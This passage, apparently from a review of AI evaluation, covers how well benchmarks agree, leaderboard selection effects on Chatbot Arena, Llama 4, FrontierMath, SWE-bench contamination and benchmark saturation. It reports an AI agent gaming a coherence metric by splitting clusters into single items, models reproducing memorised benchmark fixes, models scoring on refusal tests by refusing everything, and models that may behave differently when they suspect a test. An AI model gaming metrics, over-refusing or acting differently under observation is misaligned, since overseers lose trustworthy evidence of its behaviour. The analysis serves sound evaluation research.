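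The first method was to rank the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and compare the rankings in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

Scores on benchmarks with the same capability label correlated fairly well. Scores on benchmarks with the same safety label often did not. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text had correlations near or below zero. A model near the top of one bias benchmark could therefore be near the bottom of another. Desai and colleagues offer two possible explanations: the tests may be poor, or "bias" may cover several things that need not go together. They compare bias to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs, including heart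 rate and breathing, that can vary separately. Either way, when a company reports a good result on one bias benchmark, its customers learn little about how the model would do on another.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct, pairs of benchmarks with different labels agreed as closely as pairs with the same label, with a difference in average correlation of 0.00 after rounding. Knowing that two benchmarks both claim to test reasoning therefore does not help predict how closely their rankings will match.

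### The same comparison, question by question

Rankings discard a lot of information, so the team also looked at answers to single questions. For this they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}},$$

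where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half.

The team took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. The team then compared how well the two versions predicted the hidden answers, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks test different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict clearly better.

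| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities helped less than treating two tests of reasoning as measuring separate abilities. The last row is a check that the method can find a difference where there is one. Over-refusal tests consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a model loses marks for declining to answer them. These tests exist because a model can score well on refusal tests by declining too readily. Models that scored higher on refusal did tend to score lower on over-refusal (an average rank correlation of −0.42).

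The method assumes that each benchmark tests one thing, which is doubtful for some of them, especially the safety benchmarks. But its results here agree with the rankings, which do not depend on that assumption.

### When the design of a test matters more than its subject

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how their makers built them. Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately. Desai and colleagues found that scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. If "gender bias" were one stable property of a model, its gender scores on different benchmarks should agree more closely than its gender and race scores on the same benchmark.

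They also tested the effect of score format, using the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Some of these have multiple-choice answers, some compare a free answer with a reference, and some use a second language model as a judge. Shared use of such a judge predicted agreement between two benchmarks much better than a shared concept did. But all the benchmarks in this group with a language-model judge test refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate. That one benchmark is multiple-choice, and its rankings looked more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of the other refusal tests, which suggests that format may have an effect of its own.

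BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the passage. A model that assumes men are stronger will get this wrong, but so will a model that is bad at noticing what a passage leaves out. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

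Bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that this comparison sets a low bar, and BBQ accuracy does still respond to bias. But it can also rise because a model has become better at reading, so a reader who sees it rise from one version to the next cannot tell whether the model has become fairer. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 both used BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark, according to Desai and colleagues.

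A similar ambiguity affects WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security that treats correct answers as a sign of hazardous knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 sampled questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A model that knows the material but refuses to answer therefore looks like one that doesn't know it. The two models would need different precautions, because someone might persuade the first one to answer.

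### Whether capabilities really do rise together

The poor separation between capability benchmarks could arise even if each benchmark measures what it claims to, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. A good test of reasoning and a good test of knowledge could therefore rank models alike. Similarly, vocabulary and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen, because older children do better at both, but this would not mean that the vocabulary test measures arithmetic. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for models' general ability.

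*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes earlier studies that give this reading some support. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between 34 tasks across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models, found an average correlation of 0.73 and a single factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They had first tried to sort the tasks into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, but could not get an acceptable fit. This is a reason for caution about Freiesleben's proposal to use that theory as a starting point for models, although the leaderboard's tasks were not designed to test it.

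If models' capabilities rise together, as children's do with age, it should be possible to find the equivalent of age and correct for it. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tried the obvious candidate, model size, in an Oxford master's thesis. The thesis used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm, working through logical formulas and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and no pair was negatively correlated.

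Kearns then fitted a curve for each task that predicts a model's score from its size alone:

$$\text{score} = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\log n - \beta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is the score from pure guessing (0.5 when there are two options), $\beta$ is the task's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with size. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task that asks for humorous alterations of band and film names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. Subtracting the curve from a model's score shows how much better or worse it did than others of its size. Kearns correlated these differences and found an average correlation of 0.48.

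Model size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains unexplained. The remaining agreement does not show that the tasks share an ability unrelated to how developers build models. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, since two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. All 19 tasks also use the same multiple-choice format, and we have seen that a shared format may produce agreement. Overlap between models also weakens the evidence. When Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard, only 591 of 3,862 remained.

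Kearns went on to look for distinct capabilities behind the scores with factor analysis, a statistical method that treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to the test. In symbols,

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ its hidden factors, $L$ the weights and $e$ the errors. An ordinary version of this analysis produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and a much smaller second one, with 16%. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was largely model size in disguise, and built a version in which size influences the factors directly and scores follow a curve like the one above. This version had two large factors in place of the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A third, with 14%, was important for much the same tasks as the small factor in the ordinary version.

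The curve seems to account for most of this result, although the thesis attributes it to the size term. When Kearns ran a version that used the curve and left size out, the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve stretches differences between scores near the floor and the ceiling, which raw percentages squeeze together. Adding size improved the fit on measures that penalise complexity, but made it slightly worse on measures that ignore complexity. Kearns's model made smaller errors than an existing method when predicting results on 12 of 19 tasks it had not seen, but the difference was well within what chance could produce ($p = 0.64$).

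These studies do not settle whether capability benchmarks fail to separate different abilities or whether models' abilities really do improve together. Correlations across existing models probably cannot settle it, because developers rarely improve one ability at a time. A better test would deliberately change one ability, for example by training a model on a large body of new facts, with nothing that should help it reason, and checking whether only its knowledge scores went up.

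A general ability that raised every score would make the safety benchmarks agree more, so it is a weaker explanation for how little they agree. This explanation also does not justify using BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias, because if the score tracks a model's general ability, a company can improve it without doing anything about bias.

### Rankings that hold when scores do not

Moritz Hardt would say that much of this criticism is misdirected. In a book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of models, and that the scores matter less. The best evidence for this view comes from image recognition in the 2010s.

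Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels under the original instructions. The best model on the old test scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new one. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

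Many researchers would have guessed the cause. After years of tuning models against one test set, they had fitted them to its particular pictures. Recht and colleagues separated this explanation from two others. If $\hat{R}$ is again the empirical error and $R$ the expected error, then

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = (R_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}}) + (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}).$$

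The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is luck in drawing the new pictures. With a test of that size, luck could account for only about one percentage point. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because they had been through more of it. They lost slightly less, since each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation is difficulty, and when the team built a test from only the easiest of its candidate pictures, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

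The episode supports both parts of Hardt's view. A barely visible difference in how people selected pictures lowered the best models' accuracy by as much as the field had gained in about five years. But the order of the models hardly changed, and AlexNet, for example, was 64th on both tests.

These new pictures were meant to resemble the old ones, so the order might not have stayed stable under a bigger change. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried to make the change as big as they could. Their dataset, also called ImageNot, matches ImageNet in scale, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but differs in almost everything else. Its categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. A program chose the pictures from a huge crawl of the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known network designs from scratch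 on this data. They expected a particular order, so they fixed the amount of tuning for every design in advance so that they could not bias the results towards it.

The nine designs' accuracy ran from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but they ranked in the same order on both datasets. Each design's improvement over AlexNet was also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers working with a quite different dataset might well have made the same discoveries.

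Wrong labels can distort scores without changing rankings. Suppose a test has two possible answers and 20% of its labels are wrong at random. A model that is right 90% of the time will match the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. A model that is right 80% of the time will match it in 68%. Both scores are much too low, but the better model still ranks higher. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work in Hardt's department, reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best use of their time for ranking models is to collect one label per item instead of several.

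Model rankings are not always this stable. For *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021), researchers trained 500 randomly chosen designs of convolutional neural networks, the dominant type in image recognition at the time, on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset called Insects but tended to do badly on one called Powerline. Salaudeen and Hardt picked landmark designs, some of them far apart in accuracy, and large gaps are easier to reproduce than small ones. Even in the ImageNet replication, the top model dropped to third place and the fourth rose to first, with only a fraction of a point between them. So the evidence supports trusting a leaderboard about large differences between methods on data fairly similar to the original, but it is little help in judging a lead of half a point.

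### Why language models strain this defence

The ImageNet results depend on researchers having trained their models on the same images, so that a better test score pointed to a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training text and seldom disclose it. If one model beats another, the reason may be a better design, more data, or training on material similar to the test. A ranking of finished models can still help someone choose a product, but it no longer shows which method worked. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves warn against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities.

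Label errors may also become harmful once models are more accurate than the people who write the reference answers. The calculation above assumed that the errors were random. If the annotators instead share a misconception, a model that repeats it gets credit for wrong answers and can outscore a better model that loses points for correct ones.

One proposed remedy for ageing tests is to make them harder by repeatedly collecting items that the current best model gets wrong, then training new models on those items. Hardt's department formalised this idea and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds.

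The remaining difficulty is combining many tasks into one ranking, which would be hard even if every task were perfect.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 |
| Model Y | 60 | 50 | 50 | 53.3 |

X has the higher mean, but Y scores higher on two of the three tasks. We can't determine which model is better overall from the scores alone, because someone has to decide whether X's 30-point lead on one task outweighs its 10-point deficits on the other two. Taking the mean assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on any other, which is hard to defend when one task is a set of law questions and another is a set of riddles.

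The mean also depends on how many tasks of each kind the test makers happened to include. If they add a fourth task that resembles the second, with the same scores of 40 and 50, the two models tie at 52.5. If they add a fifth task like it, Y leads by 52 to 50, even though neither model has changed.

Counting wins avoids comparing points across tasks, but adding weak models can then change the order of the leading ones, as Hardt reports for popular multi-task benchmarks. When only X and Y are compared, Y wins on two of the three tasks and comes first. If two weaker models join the leaderboard, one scoring 70, 30 and 30 and the other 80, 20 and 20, each model faces three rivals on three tasks, which makes nine comparisons. X wins seven of its comparisons and Y wins six, so X takes first place.

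In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of those conditions is that the order of two candidates should not depend on who else is running. Test makers who combine rankings face the same problem, so they can only choose the method whose faults they mind least.

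How much this matters depends on how far the tasks agree. If every task ranked the models in the same order, any sensible method of combining them would give that order too. Capability benchmarks agree fairly closely, so an overall capability ranking may be reasonably stable at a coarse level, whatever it measures. Safety benchmarks agree much less. The collection that Desai and colleagues analysed includes ten tests that reward a model for refusing harmful requests and three that reward it for answering harmless ones. If those thirteen were averaged into a "safety score", a model that refused everything would get about 77% and a model that refused nothing would get about 23%. With ten over-refusal tests and three refusal tests, the two scores would be swapped.

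## What happens to a measure when it becomes a target

Developers know which benchmarks their customers and investors look at, and they work to raise those scores. This can turn a fair test into a poor one, even if its items stay the same. Social scientists described this problem in the 1970s in relation to money supply targets and school tests.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Central banks began to set targets for the money supply because its growth had seemed to predict how the economy would behave, but the relationships soon broke down. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some decline was unsurprising after the 1973 oil shock, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers try to use it to control something.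 He meant it as a throwaway line, but a later comparison of several countries, described in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, found that the measure each country targeted did behave differently from the other measures.

Many people know Goodhart's law as the shorter claim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits this version to Strathern (1997). Goodhart's wording is narrower and concerns a relationship between two quantities, so the banks could still count money correctly after the count had stopped predicting anything. Similarly, a benchmark score can remain an accurate count of right answers while losing its connection with ability.

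The psychologist Donald Campbell (2011), in a paper first published in 1976, was more worried about corruption. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic when making decisions, the more reason others have to tamper with it, and the more likely it is to "corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Campbell's clearest example comes from Texarkana, where schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Most people found teaching the answers scandalous, but Campbell notes that they disagreed about whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. AI developers face the same question when they train models on problems that resemble a benchmark's.

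### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

The regressional effect requires only random error. If a score $M$ is the true quality $G$ plus noise, choosing the highest $M$ favours lucky models as well as good ones. A developer who tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score will usually overstate that version's quality.

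The extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an AI agent had to sort items into a hierarchy of clusters and was scored on how coherent the clusters were. Smaller clusters are more coherent, so the agent kept splitting them until the deep levels contained single items and the hierarchy was useless. The team then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but none of 15 runs met all three of the team's criteria. The coherence score was an internal metric, but public refusal benchmarks have the same weakness, because a model can get the top score by refusing everything.

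The causal effect occurs when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can cause this, because a model that has seen the answers may score higher without becoming more capable. Developers collect so much text from the web that they can include a benchmark in the training data by accident.

In the adversarial case, a second party with different goals responds to the proxy. Customers want a good model, and the developer wants them to choose its model. If customers choose by leaderboard, the developer has a reason to submit a version tuned for the leaderboard, as Meta did with Llama 4.

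*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional effect does not sound like what Goodhart had in mind and that "adversarial" is too broad a category. Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories do not match the original law. The categories are still useful here because they call for different fixes. Retesting the top-scoring model, for example, removes the luck from its score but not the effect of contamination.

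In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. When huge errors are fairly common, the highest scores may reflect error more than quality.

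### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true ability of 1,200 points on some scale. Each test result has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer tests every version once and publishes only the highest score.

The chance that any one result is no more than 15 points too high is about 0.933. The chance that this is true of all ten is $0.933^{10}$, or about one half. So half the time, the published score will be more than 15 points too high. The expected score of the best of $n$ versions is

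$$\mathbb{E}[\max(M_1, \ldots, M_n)] = G + c_n\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and $c_n$ grows slowly with the number of versions.

| Versions tested | Expected overstatement when σ = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

Publishing only the best of ten results overstates the score, even though each test was fair and nobody cheated. If the developer tests the winner again, its expected score is 1,200.

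Real versions also differ in quality. If their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 points too, the highest-scoring of ten will on average score about 22 points above the group's true mean. The developer was right to pick that version, but half of its lead is luck, so its score is about 11 points too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for, because statistical methods can adjust a score for the luck it probably contains. Readers can make that adjustment only if they know how many versions the developer tested.

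### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard founded in 2023, works differently from a fixed set of questions. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into scores $s$ such that, ties aside, model A beats model B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}.$$

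A lead of 15 points therefore means winning about 52% of the votes. A gain of that size can still move a model past several others when many scores are close together.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the site and could choose which result became public. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, and no academic laboratory tested any. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

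The researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to see what private testing could achieve. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was ordinary statistical noise. They were right, but noise produces the selection effect. The two scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 10 points, the same as in the example above.

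The size of the effect is harder to estimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 50 points from 20 versions and about 100 points from 10. By the formula above, these would require standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points. LMArena called the choice of spread arbitrary and estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. If the versions are equally good, an effect of around 11 points seems more plausible than one of 100. If they differ in quality, the gain can be larger, but part of it comes from choosing a version that voters do prefer. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that noise alone would rarely produce.

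LMArena also denied that its policy was secret or favoured anyone. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many as capacity allowed. It promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions. It also said that if a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. This should reduce the bias, though counting only votes cast after the developer chose which version to release would remove it.

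Private testing also gives developers data they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. Its win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% with 70%. Its results on other tasks improved little, which shows that a model can learn a leaderboard's style of question without a similar gain elsewhere. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model in place of human voters, so how far a model would climb on the Arena itself remains unknown.

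### Llama 4 and FrontierMath

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena, which puzzled users who tried it and did not find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was different from the one it released to the public. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Arena score may have been accurate for the version tested, but readers applied it to a different model, and more votes would not have corrected that error.

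FrontierMath raises a different issue. The research group Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the benchmark's very hard problems, and OpenAI used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until the release, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not show that OpenAI broke its promise or that o3's score was too high. But the value of a hidden test depends on outsiders trusting that the developer has not trained on it, and before the release they did not know they had a reason to ask whether OpenAI had.

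### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes resolved bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the report and the old code and has to write a fix. A script then checks the fix with tests the model cannot see. Some of the original tasks were impossible, so in August 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released 500 that passed, under the name SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable measure. Scores on it became the standard figure in announcements of coding models.

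Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

| Finding | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the task does not mention | 35.5% |
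| Tests check for extra functions that the task does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one case, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a programmer could fix the bug properly and still fail.

OpenAI picked these 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

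GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was barely indicated in the task description, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then checked one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google for memorised material. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions for some problems. This shows that they had seen some of the benchmark in training, but not how much this had raised their scores.

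The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. That is a fair reason to examine the evidence carefully, but the evidence also counts against OpenAI's own model. OpenAI had recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center adopted it for its dashboard. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and it retracted the recommendation.

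By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review, the more lenient of its two counts, found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of them must have been broken. The score does not show whether the model guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix or benefited from tests that let incomplete work through.

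### Models that suspect a test

So far, developers have been the ones optimising for the score, but advanced language models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. Suppose that in 96% of an evaluation's runs, a model considers that someone might be testing it.

This matters most for safety tests. An algebra exam still measures algebra when the candidate knows it is an exam, but a test of whether a model behaves well when nobody is checking depends on the model not suspecting a check. A model can consider the possibility of a test without concluding that there is one, and the 96% figure would not show that the model behaved better as a result. It would, however, make good results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, where it may have less reason for suspicion.

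An evaluator might try to compare the runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested with the runs in which it did not. In 1,000 runs, there would be only about 40 in which it did not. If the model misbehaved in 3% of those 40, the evaluator would expect about one case, far too few for a useful comparison. A model might also suspect a test without writing that down, so a run with no stated suspicion is not firm evidence that the model had none.

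### How common saturation is

A benchmark can also stop being useful because the leading models all do about equally well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this across 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed, and stagnated when the scores are close together but there is still room to improve.

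Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the team calls high saturation, and 14 of these scored at least 0.9.

The "nearly half" figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted test items. They calculated the standard error as if a test with $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For example, suppose the best model scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 75%. The benchmark's saturation index is 0.85 (high) if it is treated as having about 22 items, but 0.03 (low) if all 500 are counted. When the team counted every item, only 18.3% of the benchmarks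 stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also does not measure whether scores are near a ceiling, so it can be high for a benchmark whose scores have merely stagnated. Larger tests tend to have a lower index because their standard errors are smaller, which probably explains part of the team's finding that test size matters. The effect of age depends less on how the index is calculated, but it is weak. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those under two years old and 54.5% among those over five, a trend that was not statistically significant on its own.

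### Telling progress from gaming

Saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid and models have mastered the task. It can also result from contamination, narrow training or a test too small to separate the leading models. The scores look the same in each case, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

| Where to look | If models have mastered the task | If the gains are specific to the test |
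|---|---|---|
| New items of matched difficulty | Most of the gain carries over | Much of the gain disappears |
| Items written before and after the model's training | Similar scores | Higher scores on the older items |
| Other tests of the same ability | Scores rise there too | Scores rise little |
| Faulty items with unstated requirements | Models usually fail them | Models often pass them |

New items are the most direct check, but as with ImageNet, they may be harder than the old ones. Testing an older model on both sets helps account for this difference. Suppose an older model scores 60% on the original benchmark and 55% on the new items, while its successor scores 90% and 77%. The successor gained 30 points on the original and 22 on the new items. If the extra difficulty affects both models about equally, roughly 22 points of the gain are real and 8 are specific to the benchmark.

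Findings vary by field. The rebuilt ImageNet test revealed little overfitting after years of reuse, while some language models scored up to 8 points lower on new problems in the style of GSM8K. For older programming benchmarks, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study that found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between the items most and least like the models' training data. Some of that gap may exist because familiar problems are also easier. The rise in SWE-bench Verified scores probably reflects both progress and gaming. OpenAI still regards the early rise as a strong sign of better models but objects to reading the last few points in the same way.

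### Private tests, fresh items and audit trails

An obvious remedy is to keep the test set private. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn against relying on secrecy alone. However, their sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. Saturation also does not show that secrecy failed, because a private test should saturate too if models master the task. Keeping the test private is meant to make those high scores believable.

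When test items are secret, outsiders have to rely on whoever holds them. They cannot look for faulty questions and, as happened with FrontierMath, may not know who has access. Companies now also advertise scores on their own tests. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without describing its contents or how anyone had checked them.

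A steady supply of new items makes memorisation harder. It does not prevent developers from learning the kind of item, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, where users write new prompts every day. Good items are also expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well an item separates the best models as

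$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best models, and $z$ is the item's exposure to contamination or targeted training, from 0 to 1. The function $\phi$ is largest when difficulty and ability match. As models improve, useful items have to become harder, and fewer people are able to write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise ever faster with difficulty, which is plausible but not something the model proves. They also argue that a company that pays for such items gets only part of the benefit, so the market will supply too few.

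One proposal is to keep the live test items secret but publish the procedures, under independent governance and with public funding. Campbell drew a similar lesson from the Texarkana case, where an outside evaluator found that students had been taught the test answers. He also hoped that using several imperfect indicators together would help, but noted that others doubted it.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would have to report how people reviewed the items and which ones they removed, any unstated test requirements, how they guarded against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The selection example and Llama 4 suggest also reporting how many versions the developer tested and exactly which one earned the score. Singh and colleagues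 would go further on the Arena by forbidding developers to withdraw any result and limiting them to perhaps three private versions at a time.

An audit trail might have let users learn of SWE-bench Verified's faults sooner, though it would not have repaired them. It would also have to be detailed enough to use. OpenAI published the overall results of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. Disclosure helps only if people act on it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it still included the model's SWE-bench Pro score in its results, with an asterisk and a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

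## How benchmarks steer what AI researchers work on

Raising a benchmark score takes time that researchers could have spent on something else. When most of a field is trying to raise the same scores, benchmarks help determine which ideas get developed first. Sociologists have traced how this came about, and several groups have tried to measure it. It is harder to establish whether the field has lost anything important as a result.

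### How a number settled arguments

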